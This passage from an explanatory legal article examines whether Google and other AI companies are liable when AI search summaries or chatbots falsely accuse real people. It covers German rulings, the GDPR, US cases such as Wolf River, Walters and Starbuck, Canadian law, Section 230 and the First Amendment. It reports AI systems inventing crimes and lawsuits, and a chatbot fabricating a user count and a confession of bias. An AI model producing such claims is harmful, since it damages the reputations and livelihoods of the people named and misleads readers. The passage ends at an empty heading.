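He wrote to Google the same day, and Google answered that it would take no action. A lawyer's warning letter on 15 September also achieved nothing. On 24 September, less than four weeks after he had learned of the text, the Regional Court Aachen banned three versions of it. The court issued the order without hearing Google first, according to *Google-KI behauptet Falsches* by Löffel Abrar, a law firm that advises on such cases.

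*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the court relied expressly on the Munich judgment and extended it to AI Mode. The court also stressed that Google had known of the error and refused to act. In the court's view, Google could easily have checked the text, because its own AI would have concluded that the text was false if given the doctor's objections.

That is a poor test, because a language model may also give way to a false objection, for example from someone who really was convicted and wants the search results to look better. Comparing the text with the cited articles, as the Munich court proposed, is more reliable. The articles did not name the doctor, so they did not support the accusation against him. The missing name would not have proved his innocence, since German newspapers often leave out the names of accused people, but Google would have had no basis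 for naming him.

The Aachen order is weaker evidence about direct liability than its outcome suggests. Google had received two clear warnings, so it might well have lost under the old rule too, at least if the court considered the error obvious.

### Other courts and other laws

In an earlier decision, from September 2025, the Regional Court Hamburg also treated a machine's answer as its provider's responsibility. The case concerned a false statement by Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, and the court applied the same kind of reputation claim as the courts in Munich and Aachen. Vetrugno lists this case among several that reach similar results under different laws, and concludes that German courts are converging. But the list omits the Berlin judgment, which supports the opposite view.

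There is a parallel in copyright law. A Munich court held the operators of a language model liable when its answers infringed copyright (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). The court said responsibility could shift to users who provoke such an answer, but not to those who type a simple request. If courts applied the same reasoning to claims about reputation, Google could hardly blame a person who searched for a company's name and accepted a word that Google had suggested.

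The Frankfurt case shows a different legal route for businesses. Surgeons objected to an Overview about penis enlargement, and the court refused their application because the text was not false when read as a whole. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the judges nevertheless thought a false Overview might unfairly obstruct a business. This argument relies on Google's dominance in search, so it would not work against a small competitor.

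The Federal Court of Justice may first address this issue in a different case. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court Hamm held a company responsible for AI output under unfair competition law and allowed an appeal. Because that law differs from the rules on reputation, even a clear ruling might not settle whether Google is directly liable to people it has described falsely. No court elsewhere in the EU appears to have ruled on that question for AI search summaries.

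### What data protection law adds for individuals

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects only living people, so the Munich court held that the publishers could not use it, but a person in the doctor's position can. A false statement about a named person is inaccurate personal data, and the GDPR requires whoever is responsible for such data to take every reasonable step to correct or delete it without delay.

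The person can demand correction or deletion, and the company must normally respond within a month. If it refuses, the person can complain to a data protection authority for free and without a lawyer. The authority can order changes and impose fines. The person can also claim compensation under the GDPR, including for distress, but has to prove that the violation caused harm.

These rights are easier to apply to a stored record than to an AI answer. If a hospital's database contains a wrong date of birth, someone can correct the entry. A summary may not exist until someone searches, and Google's system writes a new one each time, as LG Berlin II noted. Deleting one answer would therefore achieve little. Google would have to stop its system from making the same connection again, perhaps by blocking summaries for that name, and the person named would struggle to check that this had worked for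 every wording of the search. The right to deletion also has an exception for freedom of expression, which Google might invoke.

None of these German rulings applied the GDPR to an AI search summary. The doctor in Aachen won under the ordinary law on reputation, as Löffel Abrar explains. The Munich judges remarked, however, that the GDPR generally takes precedence over national law where both apply. It is still undecided how the two fit together when an AI summary defames a private person. Someone who needs a false accusation removed within weeks can seek an interim injunction, the route that has worked so far. A complaint to a data protection authority costs less and may suit people who cannot afford to sue.

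## Can someone falsely described win a defamation case in the US or Canada?

Anyone falsely accused of wrongdoing in an AI search summary can sue the search company for defamation in the US or Canada, but no court in either country appears to have awarded damages over such a summary. In 2025, OpenAI won the best-known American defamation case about a chatbot. Three cases against Google are apparently still undecided. In two of them, a reader believed the false statement and acted on it, which did not happen in the OpenAI case.

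### What a US claimant must prove

The rules vary by state, but a US claimant generally has to prove that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about them, communicated it to someone else, was at fault, and caused harm.

Suppose an Overview falsely states that a dentist in Ohio lost her licence for stealing drugs. She first has to show that a reasonable reader would take the sentence as a statement of fact about her. It doesn't matter that no person wrote it, because the test is how a reasonable reader would understand it. Google can argue that everyone knows AI makes mistakes, so a reasonable reader would treat the sentence as a guess. That argument helped OpenAI win a defamation case.

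In defamation law, "publication" means communicating a statement to a third person. Some courts presume that somebody has read a newspaper article, but Google's system may write an Overview for a single search. If only the dentist has seen it, there is no publication. She needs a patient or colleague who also saw it, or records from Google showing that someone else did.

Harm is easiest to prove when a customer has cancelled an order. Some states, including Delaware but not Tennessee, presume harm when an accusation is especially damaging, as Judge Adams (2026) explains in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

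Fault is the hardest element to apply to a machine. Private individuals generally have to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant did not take reasonable care. Public figures, such as politicians and celebrities, have to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or acted with reckless disregard for whether it was true. Despite the name, it does not require ill will. Public figures also need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally require.

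Judges developed these standards for human publishers. A court can ask a newspaper reporter what she checked and whether she had doubts, but nobody at Google reads an Overview before it appears. According to Adams, actual malice depends on the state of mind of the people in the organisation who were responsible for the publication. Those people don't know a false sentence exists until someone complains, so actual malice is almost impossible to prove unless they built the system to produce falsehoods.

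Negligence fits better because it can concern how a company designed and tested its system. Law professor Eugene Volokh compares such claims to lawsuits over defective products in *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy). A car maker can be liable for badly designed brakes even if nobody there knew about a particular crash.

### Wolf River Electric and the lawsuit that never happened

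Wolf River Electric, which sells and installs solar panels in Minnesota, brought the main American case about AI Overviews. Around 2 September 2024, its employees found an Overview stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceiving customers. The attorney general had never sued it. The complaint, included in Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), reproduces several versions of the false statement.

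| Search | What the Overview stated |
|---|---|
| "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" | The attorney general is currently suing the company |
| The same words, another version | The attorney general sued it in 2022, along with other solar companies |
| "Wolf River Electric lawsuit update today" | The suit dates from April 2022 and is still going on |
| "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement" | The attorney general sued solar lenders, including Wolf River, and has returned over $300,000 to consumers |
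| "Wolf River Electric sued by attorney general" | The attorney general sued several solar lenders, including Wolf River, in March 2024 |

The Overviews disagreed about the date of the lawsuit and about what Wolf River does, which has never included lending money. Some of them were probably based on a real lawsuit, which the attorney general filed against a group of solar companies in April 2022. The first Overview in the table cited his announcement of that suit and a local news report about it. According to the complaint, neither page mentions Wolf River.

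The other two sources were a customer review and a *Minnesota Star Tribune* article about homeowners who had paid hidden fees for solar panels. The complaint says the article didn't report a lawsuit against Wolf River, but it doesn't say the article never mentions the company. Google's system may therefore have found Wolf River's name in one article about solar sales and the lawsuit in another, and combined them.

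Google's autocomplete also suggested most of these searches to people who typed the company's name. The complaint quotes Google's explanation that such suggestions reflect real searches. If so, people were already searching for a lawsuit, though perhaps only because they had read about one in an Overview.

### The lost contracts

Late in 2024, Wolf River's sales staff noticed that an unusual number of customers were cancelling. When they asked why, former customers said that Google searches had turned up a settlement with the attorney general, according to Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint's account of one cancellation. On 5 March 2025, a customer contacted the company about the supposed lawsuit, then cancelled a $150,000 contract even though the chief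 executive had explained that Google was wrong.

The company's estimate of its total losses will be much harder to prove. In March 2025 it told Google that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and in June it put its damages at between $110 million and $210 million. At $150,000 per contract, $24.7 million would be about 165 contracts and $210 million would be 1,400. The profit lost on a contract is also less than its price, because Wolf River would have had to buy the panels and pay people to install them. The company would also have to show that customers left because of the Overviews, rather than a bad review or a cheaper offer.

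### Seven months in the wrong court

Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota state court on 11 March 2025. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports that four of the company's officers, whose names had also appeared in Overviews, are claimants too. On 9 June Google moved the case to federal court, which large companies often prefer because they fear a state court will favour a local business.

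US law allows a defendant to move a case from state to federal court when the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, but the defendant must do so within 30 days of learning that the case qualifies. Google received the letter claiming $24.7 million on 14 March, so the deadline passed in mid-April. In January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case back to the state court. No later ruling appears to have been published, and no court has yet decided whether the Overviews were defamatory.

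According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the case is considerably stronger than earlier AI cases because Wolf River does not seem to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of real losses. If both are true, Wolf River would have to prove only negligence. Its best argument may be that Google could have checked the Overview against its four sources and found that two don't mention the company. The Munich court expected such a check. A Minnesota jury would have to decide whether reasonable care requires one for every Overview, including billions about films and sports results.

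### Why OpenAI beat Mark Walters

The journalist Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a complaint from a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and asked for a summary. AEI, a US think tank, reports that ChatGPT warned him it couldn't open the link and had no information about the period when the lawsuit began. But after several more attempts, it produced a summary in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, of embezzling the foundation's money.

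Riehl was on the foundation's board and found this suspicious. Within 90 minutes he knew that ChatGPT had made it up, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

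She gave three reasons, any one of which would have been enough, according to Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026). The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact, given OpenAI's general disclaimers and the specific warnings in his conversation. Riehl had also admitted that he didn't believe it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

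Walters also couldn't prove fault. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it sometimes invented things. Cason replied that Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. He couldn't show even negligence, because OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors and warned users about the rest. That summary comes from OpenAI's lawyers, Gibson Dunn, who report that the judge adopted all their arguments. Third, Walters could not recover any damages.

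### OpenAI's defences and an unrequested summary

A Georgia trial court's decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but Google already relies on it. How much it helps Google depends on how similar the cases are.

| | Walters v. OpenAI | Wolf River v. Google |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | A journalist on the foundation's board | People deciding whether to buy solar panels |
| Warnings | General disclaimers, plus notice that ChatGPT could not open the document | Probably only Google's general warning |
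| Sources shown | None that ChatGPT had been able to read | Links to four web pages |
| Reader's reaction | Realised within 90 minutes that it was false | One cancelled a contract, according to the complaint |
| Loss | None recoverable | A $150,000 contract, with many more alleged |

The argument about warnings is weaker for AI Overviews. Riehl chose to use a chatbot, knew it could make things up, and saw a message that it did not have the document. Someone who looks up a solar company gets the Overview without asking for it, with links that seem to confirm it and at most a line stating that AI can make mistakes. Wolf River could also quote Google's 2024 claim that Overviews show only information backed up by top web results. Given that claim, it is hard to argue that no reasonable reader would believe an Overview.

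If Wolf River can prove its account of the lost contract, the grounds that Riehl did not believe the claim and that there were no damages would not apply to its case.

Google has a better chance with the argument about fault. If actual malice requires knowing that a particular answer is probably false, a known error rate isn't enough, because at the 9% that Oumi measured, any given Overview is probably right. A public figure who had never complained to Google would then almost certainly lose.

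Google could respond to a negligence claim as OpenAI did, by arguing that it does at least as much as its competitors to prevent errors. But Google's system, unlike OpenAI's, could have checked its answer against the pages it cited, and Google could also have shown the ordinary links without an Overview. If an expert testified that either precaution was practical, a jury could find Google negligent even if every other search company made the same mistakes.

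### Starbuck v. Google

The case with the most detailed ruling concerns Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against companies' diversity policies. In 2025 he sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He later dropped the Meta case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). As part of the settlement, Meta hired him to advise on political bias in its chatbot, techyes' *Anti diversity activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google now* reports. The settlement's exact terms are unknown, and it left no ruling that other claimants could use.

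In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google in Delaware for $15 million. He lists 22 false statements, including that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not argue that any of them are true.

According to the court's opinion, all 22 statements in this case date from between August and October 2025, long after Google had merged Bard, its first chatbot, into Gemini. News reports still often describe the case as being about Bard, and a Google spokesperson said the claims mostly concerned Bard errors that the company had addressed in 2023, according to PPC Land. Starbuck uses those earlier errors as evidence that Google knew about the problem. The court refers to all the products as "Google AI", so it is unclear whether any of the 22 statements appeared in an Overview.

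On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused Google's request to dismiss the case. This is a limited victory for the claimant, because at this stage a judge assumes that his allegations are true and asks whether he could win. *Can AI Libel You?* (Hoover Institution, 2026) notes that Delaware's rules are unusually generous to claimants, since winning only has to be possible, not plausible or likely. Google had also accepted, for the purposes of this request, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not rule on that question.

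The decision lets Starbuck proceed to discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Walters's case also reached that stage. Cason refused to dismiss it in January 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*, but ruled against him 16 months later.

### A chatbot's confession

Some of Starbuck's evidence is very weak. To show publication, he relies partly on an answer from Google's AI, according to which it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Another answer included an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike.

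Google objected that Starbuck can't claim the system routinely produces falsehoods and also rely on its statements about itself as evidence. Adams accepted those statements for now, because nobody has yet presented evidence about what information the system can access about its users and its own design. They should carry little weight at trial, because a language model can produce a precise number without any record behind it, just as it can invent a criminal conviction. Google's records would be far better evidence.

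Starbuck's more ordinary evidence is that two people approached him about things they had learned from a Google AI product, and one of them believed he had been at the Capitol. He hasn't identified them, and his lawyer conceded that they would eventually have to testify.

Adams found the Walters decision of little use to Google at this stage, partly because Cason had ruled after discovery. By then OpenAI could prove which warnings Riehl saw, whereas Google had not yet shown which warnings Starbuck's readers saw. In Delaware, it is also enough that a reader would understand a statement as damaging, even if that reader didn't believe it. A claimant there could therefore win even if the only known reader didn't believe the text, though the damages might be small.

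### Does a complaint create fault?

Because the parties treat Starbuck as a public figure, he has to prove actual malice, and his complaints to Google are probably his best evidence. He posted about Bard's statements on X in December 2023 and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received two letters from him, dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 statements appeared on 14 August.

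Google argued that telling its lawyers is not the same as telling the people responsible for its AI. Adams was not convinced that the legal department has no part in policing the system, since building and managing it is a team effort. She considered it possible that the letters listed the same false statements and reached the right people, who could have acted but didn't. Starbuck will have to prove all of this, and the court hasn't seen the letters.

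Volokh has argued since 2023 that complaints can create fault in this way, and his article *Large Libel Models?* (Volokh, 2023) is the standard starting point for the subject. As the Columbia Journalism Review summarises his view, a company that learns its program is producing a specific libel and takes no action is acting with reckless disregard for the truth. This solves much of the problem of the missing author, because after a complaint somebody at Google knows the sentence is false, even though nobody there wrote it.

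It is less clear how much a complaint covers. Suppose Starbuck's letter of 31 July objected only to a false accusation of rape. Google would then have known about that accusation, but not that its system would claim on 17 October that he had shot a man. Someone may never be able to prove actual malice if a complaint counts only for the falsehood it identifies and the system keeps inventing new crimes. But if one complaint makes Google responsible for everything its system later writes about a person, people with real convictions could use complaints to get accurate summaries removed.

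The same-falsehood rule would be enough for Wolf River, since the Overviews kept repeating one false claim in different words. Google has known of that claim since at least March 2025, when it received the complaint. Unlike a chatbot company, a search company can also respond easily by turning off Overviews for searches that combine a person's name with a crime, while keeping the ordinary links.

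### Volokh's case for liability, and a reply

Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* that warnings don't protect AI companies. He says a user who accepts a chatbot's terms may give up some of their own rights, but this doesn't waive the rights of a person the chatbot defames. He also argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know there is a considerable risk of error. For example, people may avoid a dentist because of a rumour they only half believe.

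Volokh thinks negligence claims are also possible, especially by private individuals who have lost work or income. The Columbia Journalism Review mentions a possible example from Maryland, where the technologist Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft because its Bing search had confused him with a convicted man named Jeffrey Battle. It seems reasonable to expect a system that writes about people's crimes to distinguish between two spellings of a first name.

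Eugene Volokh admits that liability would be costly. Judges and jurors without technical training would have to decide which designs are practical, as they already do with cars and medicines. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he also expects many more claims, sound or not, and considers whether the law should change. Some companies might respond to the risk of liability by refusing to answer any questions about people, which would also remove many accurate answers.

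Dan Burk, another legal scholar, rejects the idea of AI libel at a more basic level. According to a course page called *AI and Defamation*, he argues in his 2024 article *Asemic Defamation* that AI output isn't meaningful enough to defame anyone. "Asemic" writing looks like text but has no meaning.

Courts in defamation cases ask what a reasonable reader would understand, not what the speaker meant, and this weakens Burk's argument. Wolf River's customer apparently understood the Overview well enough to cancel a $150,000 contract. A company that sells its product as a source of answers is also in an awkward position if it argues in court that the answers have no meaning. The lack of a speaker matters much more for fault, the issue on which Walters failed and Starbuck still has the most to prove.

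### Ashley MacIsaac and the Canadian rule

Ashley MacIsaac, a well-known fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, learned in December 2025 that an AI Overview falsely described him as a sex offender. The Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, confronted him with the text and cancelled one of his concerts. The First Nation later apologised publicly.

In February 2026 he sued Google in Ontario. According to CKOM, a Canadian radio station, he alleges that the Overview falsely described him as convicted of sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm. Search Engine Journal reports that he is seeking at least $1.5 million. No court has tested his claims.

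MacIsaac doesn't have to prove fault. In Canada's common-law provinces, which include Ontario but not Quebec, a claimant has to show that the words would harm the claimant's reputation in the eyes of a reasonable person, that they referred to the claimant, and that the defendant communicated them to someone else. The Supreme Court of Canada set out this test in *Grant v. Torstar* in 2009. If the claimant shows all three, the court hearing the case presumes that the words are false and caused harm, and the defendant has to prove a defence. Fame makes no difference, because Canada's Supreme Court declined in 1995 to adopt the American rule on actual malice.

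What Google knew can still matter to its defence. One defence protects publishers who report on matters of public interest and diligently try to check their facts. Google would struggle to use it if no person or system checked the convictions. Another protects those who only distribute other people's words, such as booksellers, if they had no reason to suspect a libel. To use that defence, Google would have to argue that the Overview was somebody else's statement, the argument it lost in Munich. Canada's Supreme Court held in 2011 that a link alone does not publish the page it leads to, but an Overview states the accusation itself.

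The difference in law could decide a case like MacIsaac's. A US court would probably treat him as a public figure and require him to prove actual malice. He seems to have learned of the Overview only when the concert was at risk, so Google had probably received no complaint from him before then. On those facts, he would probably lose in the US despite the cancelled concert, whereas in Ontario Google needs a defence.

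## Do Section 230 and the First Amendment protect the company?

Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for what other people post, probably does not protect Google when an AI Overview makes an accusation that none of its sources made. It may protect Google when an Overview accurately summarizes someone else's false statement. No US court appears to have decided either question for an AI search summary. The First Amendment makes defamation harder to prove but has never blocked defamation claims altogether.

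### Information provided by someone else

Congress passed *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* in 1996. The law forbids courts to treat an online service "as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". It defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online.

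Suppose a customer falsely writes on a review site that a roofing firm steals deposits. The customer provided the information, so the firm can sue the customer but not the site. Courts have generally applied this rule even when the site knew the claim was false, so a complaint from the firm doesn't end the site's protection, as it would under the German rule for search results.

The words "in part" mean that a statement can have two providers. If the customer had only called the firm slow, and the site's staff had added the line about stolen deposits, the site would be responsible for that line.

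Section 230 also covers companies whose software can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". Digesting a text means condensing it, so Google's best argument under the statute rests on this wording.

### Adding to what makes a statement unlawful

Courts have had to decide when a service that handles other people's content has helped to develop it. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, a website helps to develop content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct" (quoted in Tushnet, 2026, *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*).

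The leading case, from 2008, concerned Roommates.com, a site for finding roommates. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. Fair housing groups alleged illegal discrimination. The court held that Section 230 didn't protect the site for its own questions or the answers it required, but did protect it for what users wrote in an open comment box.

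The judges also explained how the test applies to editing. A site keeps its protection if it shortens a user's message or corrects the spelling, but not if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone "did not steal the artwork," because that edit turns a harmless sentence into a libel.

A 2016 case from another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, is closer to AI search. Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name and found a Google extract that showed the words "indecency with a child" just before the name of a lawsuit he had brought. The words came from an unrelated case listed next to his in a digest of Texas rulings. The court ruled for Google because Google had only shown shortened text from someone else's page.

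### Four sentences about a roofing firm

Suppose the two invented roofing firms from earlier are American, with Brindlecote Roofing in Ohio and Brindlecote Roofs in Oregon. The table applies the test to four false statements about the Ohio firm.

| Type of output | What the source states | What Google shows | Is Google protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied snippet | A blogger falsely writes that the Ohio firm steals deposits | The blogger's own words | Yes |
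| Faithful paraphrase | The same | The same accusation in new words | Unclear |
| Merged firms | A newspaper correctly reports that a court fined the Oregon firm | A court fined the Ohio firm | Probably not |
| Claim found in no source | Nothing about a crime | The Ohio firm's owner is in prison for fraud | Almost certainly not |

A copied snippet is the easiest case for the company to defend. Even Eric Schnapper, a lawyer who was suing Google, told the U.S. Supreme Court in 2023 that Google would not be liable for an extract that called John Doe a shoplifter, because Google didn't write it.

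Google's system chose every word of the paraphrase, so Google is arguably responsible "in part" for creating the sentence. But the harmful accusation came entirely from the blogger. Under the material contribution test, rewording that adds nothing to the accusation is like correcting its spelling, because the meaning is unchanged.

That argument works only if the paraphrase is faithful. If the blogger wrote that one customer "suspects" theft and the Overview states the theft as fact, the system has changed the meaning, much as deleting the word "not" would.

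In the merged summary, every source is accurate and only the Overview is false. Google could cite the O'Kroley case, in which a search extract was protected even though it combined text misleadingly. But that extract only placed two pieces of someone else's text side by side, while the Overview contains a new sentence that attributes one firm's fine to the other.

A ruling about LiveRamp, a data company, also weakens Google's Section 230 defense. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a court treated LiveRamp as the content provider of the files it had compiled on people from various sources.

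No other provider supplied the invented prison sentence. *Defamation by chatbot*, a Daily Journal article from Starbuck's side of the dispute with Google, makes this argument about Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company. Google might reply that the claim came from its training text or from the person searching, but someone who types "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" is asking a question and hasn't accused the company of anything.

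Outsiders may find it hard to tell which of the four types a real Overview belongs to, because they can't see the extracts the model received, and a linked page that agrees with a sentence may not be its source. To rely on Section 230, Google might have to disclose the extracts.

### Digesting and creating

Supporters of protection argue that an AI system only processes what others have written. Jess Miers, a lawyer who has made this case since 2023, argues that AI sorts, curates and edits material without changing its meaning. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), she calls these "classically protected activities". Her description fits the faithful paraphrase well, but not the merged firms, where the meaning changed.

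The opponents include Senator Ron Wyden and former Representative Christopher Cox, who wrote the statute. Wyden and Cox (2023) argue that the law does not protect anyone who creates content even in part, and that generative AI creates content by definition. Wyden repeated this view in February 2026 and named Google's Gemini as an example, according to Ziegler (2026). However, judges usually give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades after passing it. Their argument also moves quickly from the fact that a model produces text to the conclusion that it created the information in that text.

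Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the same issue in *Gonzalez v. Google*, the case Schnapper was arguing. The family of a woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks had sued over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. Gorsuch assumed that choosing, analysing and digesting content are protected, and said that search engines typically do this. He then said that AI "generates poetry, it generates polemics today", which goes beyond digesting and "is not protected".

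In that remark, Gorsuch was setting out assumptions for a question, although people often quote the second half as a sign that the Court would refuse to protect AI. An Overview is also more like a digest than a poem. The Court decided the case three months later without interpreting Section 230, because the family's underlying claims failed.

Lawfare's *Does Section 230 Protect ChatGPT* used his question to start a debate between Miers and Matt Perault, a technology policy researcher who thinks the law doesn't cover generated text. Their disagreement is narrower for search than for chatbots because a search summary is supposed to have sources, and Miers's argument gets stronger the more closely the summary follows them.

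### The first ruling on generated text

The closest ruling, from March 2026, concerned advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who had lost money in a share scam on Facebook sued Meta in California, alleging that its AI tool had written some of the scammers' text. Judge Richard Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defence. He wrote that the tool needed the scammers' input, but that the added language "is still the creation of Meta" (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*).

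On the same day, Seeborg accepted the defence in a related case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which scammers had used the plaintiffs' likenesses to fake endorsements. The rulings differed because the *Suddeth* plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithm had spread the ads, not that Meta had helped to write them.

Goldman suggests *Bouck* could mean that Section 230 covers a model's output only where it copies text word for word. On that reading, even a faithful paraphrase would be unprotected. But the investors alleged that Meta's tool had produced some of the false statements itself, so the judge didn't have to consider a tool that merely rewords a lie. He also had to assume the allegations were true.

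The investors still lost in June. They had argued that Meta's own false statements led them to buy shares, and a case like that belongs under federal securities law. Someone suing Google for defamation wouldn't face that problem, because proving that Google wrote the sentence helps to overcome Section 230 and also supports the defamation claim.

Google did not rely on Section 230 in the Starbuck case, which produced the one detailed ruling on its AI and defamation. Its motion challenged publication, fault and damages, and Adams's opinion never mentions the statute. It is unclear whether Google has raised the defence in Wolf River's case.

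The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that AI companies may show such restraint because they benefit from the uncertainty. A court that examined the question might find that AI output is neither other people's information nor speech. A simpler explanation is that Google thinks its other arguments are better.

The defence has also become less valuable. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses it Section 230 protection, according to EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026). Previously, a company could hope that an appeals court would end the case before the expensive exchange of evidence. Now it may have to go through a whole trial before it can appeal. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually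 Mattered* (2026) describes this as the loss of the law's main benefit.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle the matter, but none of the main proposals appears to have become law by December 2026.

In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would remove protection whenever the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence", according to R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*. Under the bill, Google would have no Section 230 defence for any of the four statements, including the copied one, if they appeared in an Overview.

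The bill's wording may be too broad. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute warns that a website could lose protection for its users' posts because it uses AI to recommend or moderate them. That is a good reason to limit the bill to text the AI writes, but not a reason to protect that text.

A more drastic bill, from Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham, would end Section 230 after two years. Its supporters hope the deadline would force Congress and technology companies to agree on a replacement, according to techyes.pages.dev's *Section 230 turns 30 social media addiction cases sunset* (2026). Without one, Google could face claims over its ordinary links and snippets as well as its summaries. The First Amendment would still block some of those claims, but probably fewer than Section 230 does, as Brannon and Holmes (2024) explain in *Section 230*, an overview for Congress.

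A third proposal, the Algorithm Accountability Act, has sponsors from both parties in both chambers. It targets certain social media platforms, so it would probably not affect Overviews. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on Section 230 in March 2026, but Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, describes the debate as "endlessly stuck in the mud".

### Whose speech is an Overview?

If Section 230 doesn't apply, Google can still raise a First Amendment defense. It first has to establish that the case involves somebody's speech. Jeff Kosseff, a legal scholar, told MPR News (2026) that it is unsettled whether the rights belong to the technology company, the person who prompts the AI or the person who receives the information.

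The legal case for the company starts with rulings on ordinary search results. In 2014 a federal court in New York rejected a lawsuit by democracy activists who accused the Chinese search engine Baidu of hiding their writing. The court treated the choice of results as protected editorial judgment. It didn't matter that a program chose the results, because people had written the program and built their judgments into it, according to Law360's *High Court Social Media Speech Ruling Could Implicate AI*.

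The Supreme Court took a similar view of social media in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how platforms moderate posts. The majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own rules. But the Court sent both cases back to lower courts and did not consider text written by AI. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it leaves moderation decisions to an AI system.

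Her doubt applies more strongly to an Overview. Google's engineers decide how the system treats sources in general, but none of them decides to state that a particular roofer is in prison. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that AI output is not protected speech because no person is using it to communicate an idea of their own.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson reach the opposite conclusion, mainly because the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information. A state therefore could not simply ban a program's output on abortion or an election. This seems the better argument for protecting search summaries, because it doesn't depend on anyone at Google having intended the statement.

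*Garcia v. Character Technologies* touched on both views. A mother sued a chatbot maker after her teenage son killed himself. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). She allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties settled in January 2026, according to swspeech.pages.dev, an anonymous website that follows such cases, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

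A later case also left the question open. In September 2026, a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake nude images. He found that the company had not shown urgent harm and did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

### Two defences that pull in opposite directions

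Google's two defences are awkward to combine. Under Section 230 it has to argue that someone else provided the information, but if it claims First Amendment protection as a speaker, it has to argue that the Overview expresses Google's own judgment.

A company can sometimes claim both protections. A newspaper that prints readers' letters expresses a judgment by choosing them, but the opinions in the letters remain the readers'. Online services have long relied on that distinction, using the First Amendment to defend their choice of what to show and Section 230 to avoid liability for what the content says.

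But the Third Circuit, an appeals court in the eastern US, rejected the combination of defenses in a case against TikTok in August 2024. A ten-year-old girl had died after trying a "blackout challenge" from a video that TikTok recommended to her. The court reasoned that if a feed is the platform's own expression, as *Moody* suggests, Section 230 doesn't protect the recommendation. Other courts disagree, and Seeborg's ruling in *Suddeth* protected similar promotion.

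AI Overviews are harder for Google to defend than a recommended video was for TikTok, because TikTok chose a video that somebody else had made, while Google's system chooses the pages and writes the sentences. Google could avoid some of the conflict between the two defenses by relying on its readers' right to receive information instead of its own right to speak. But it would still have to explain who else provided a claim that appears on none of the pages.

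### Why protected speech can still be libel

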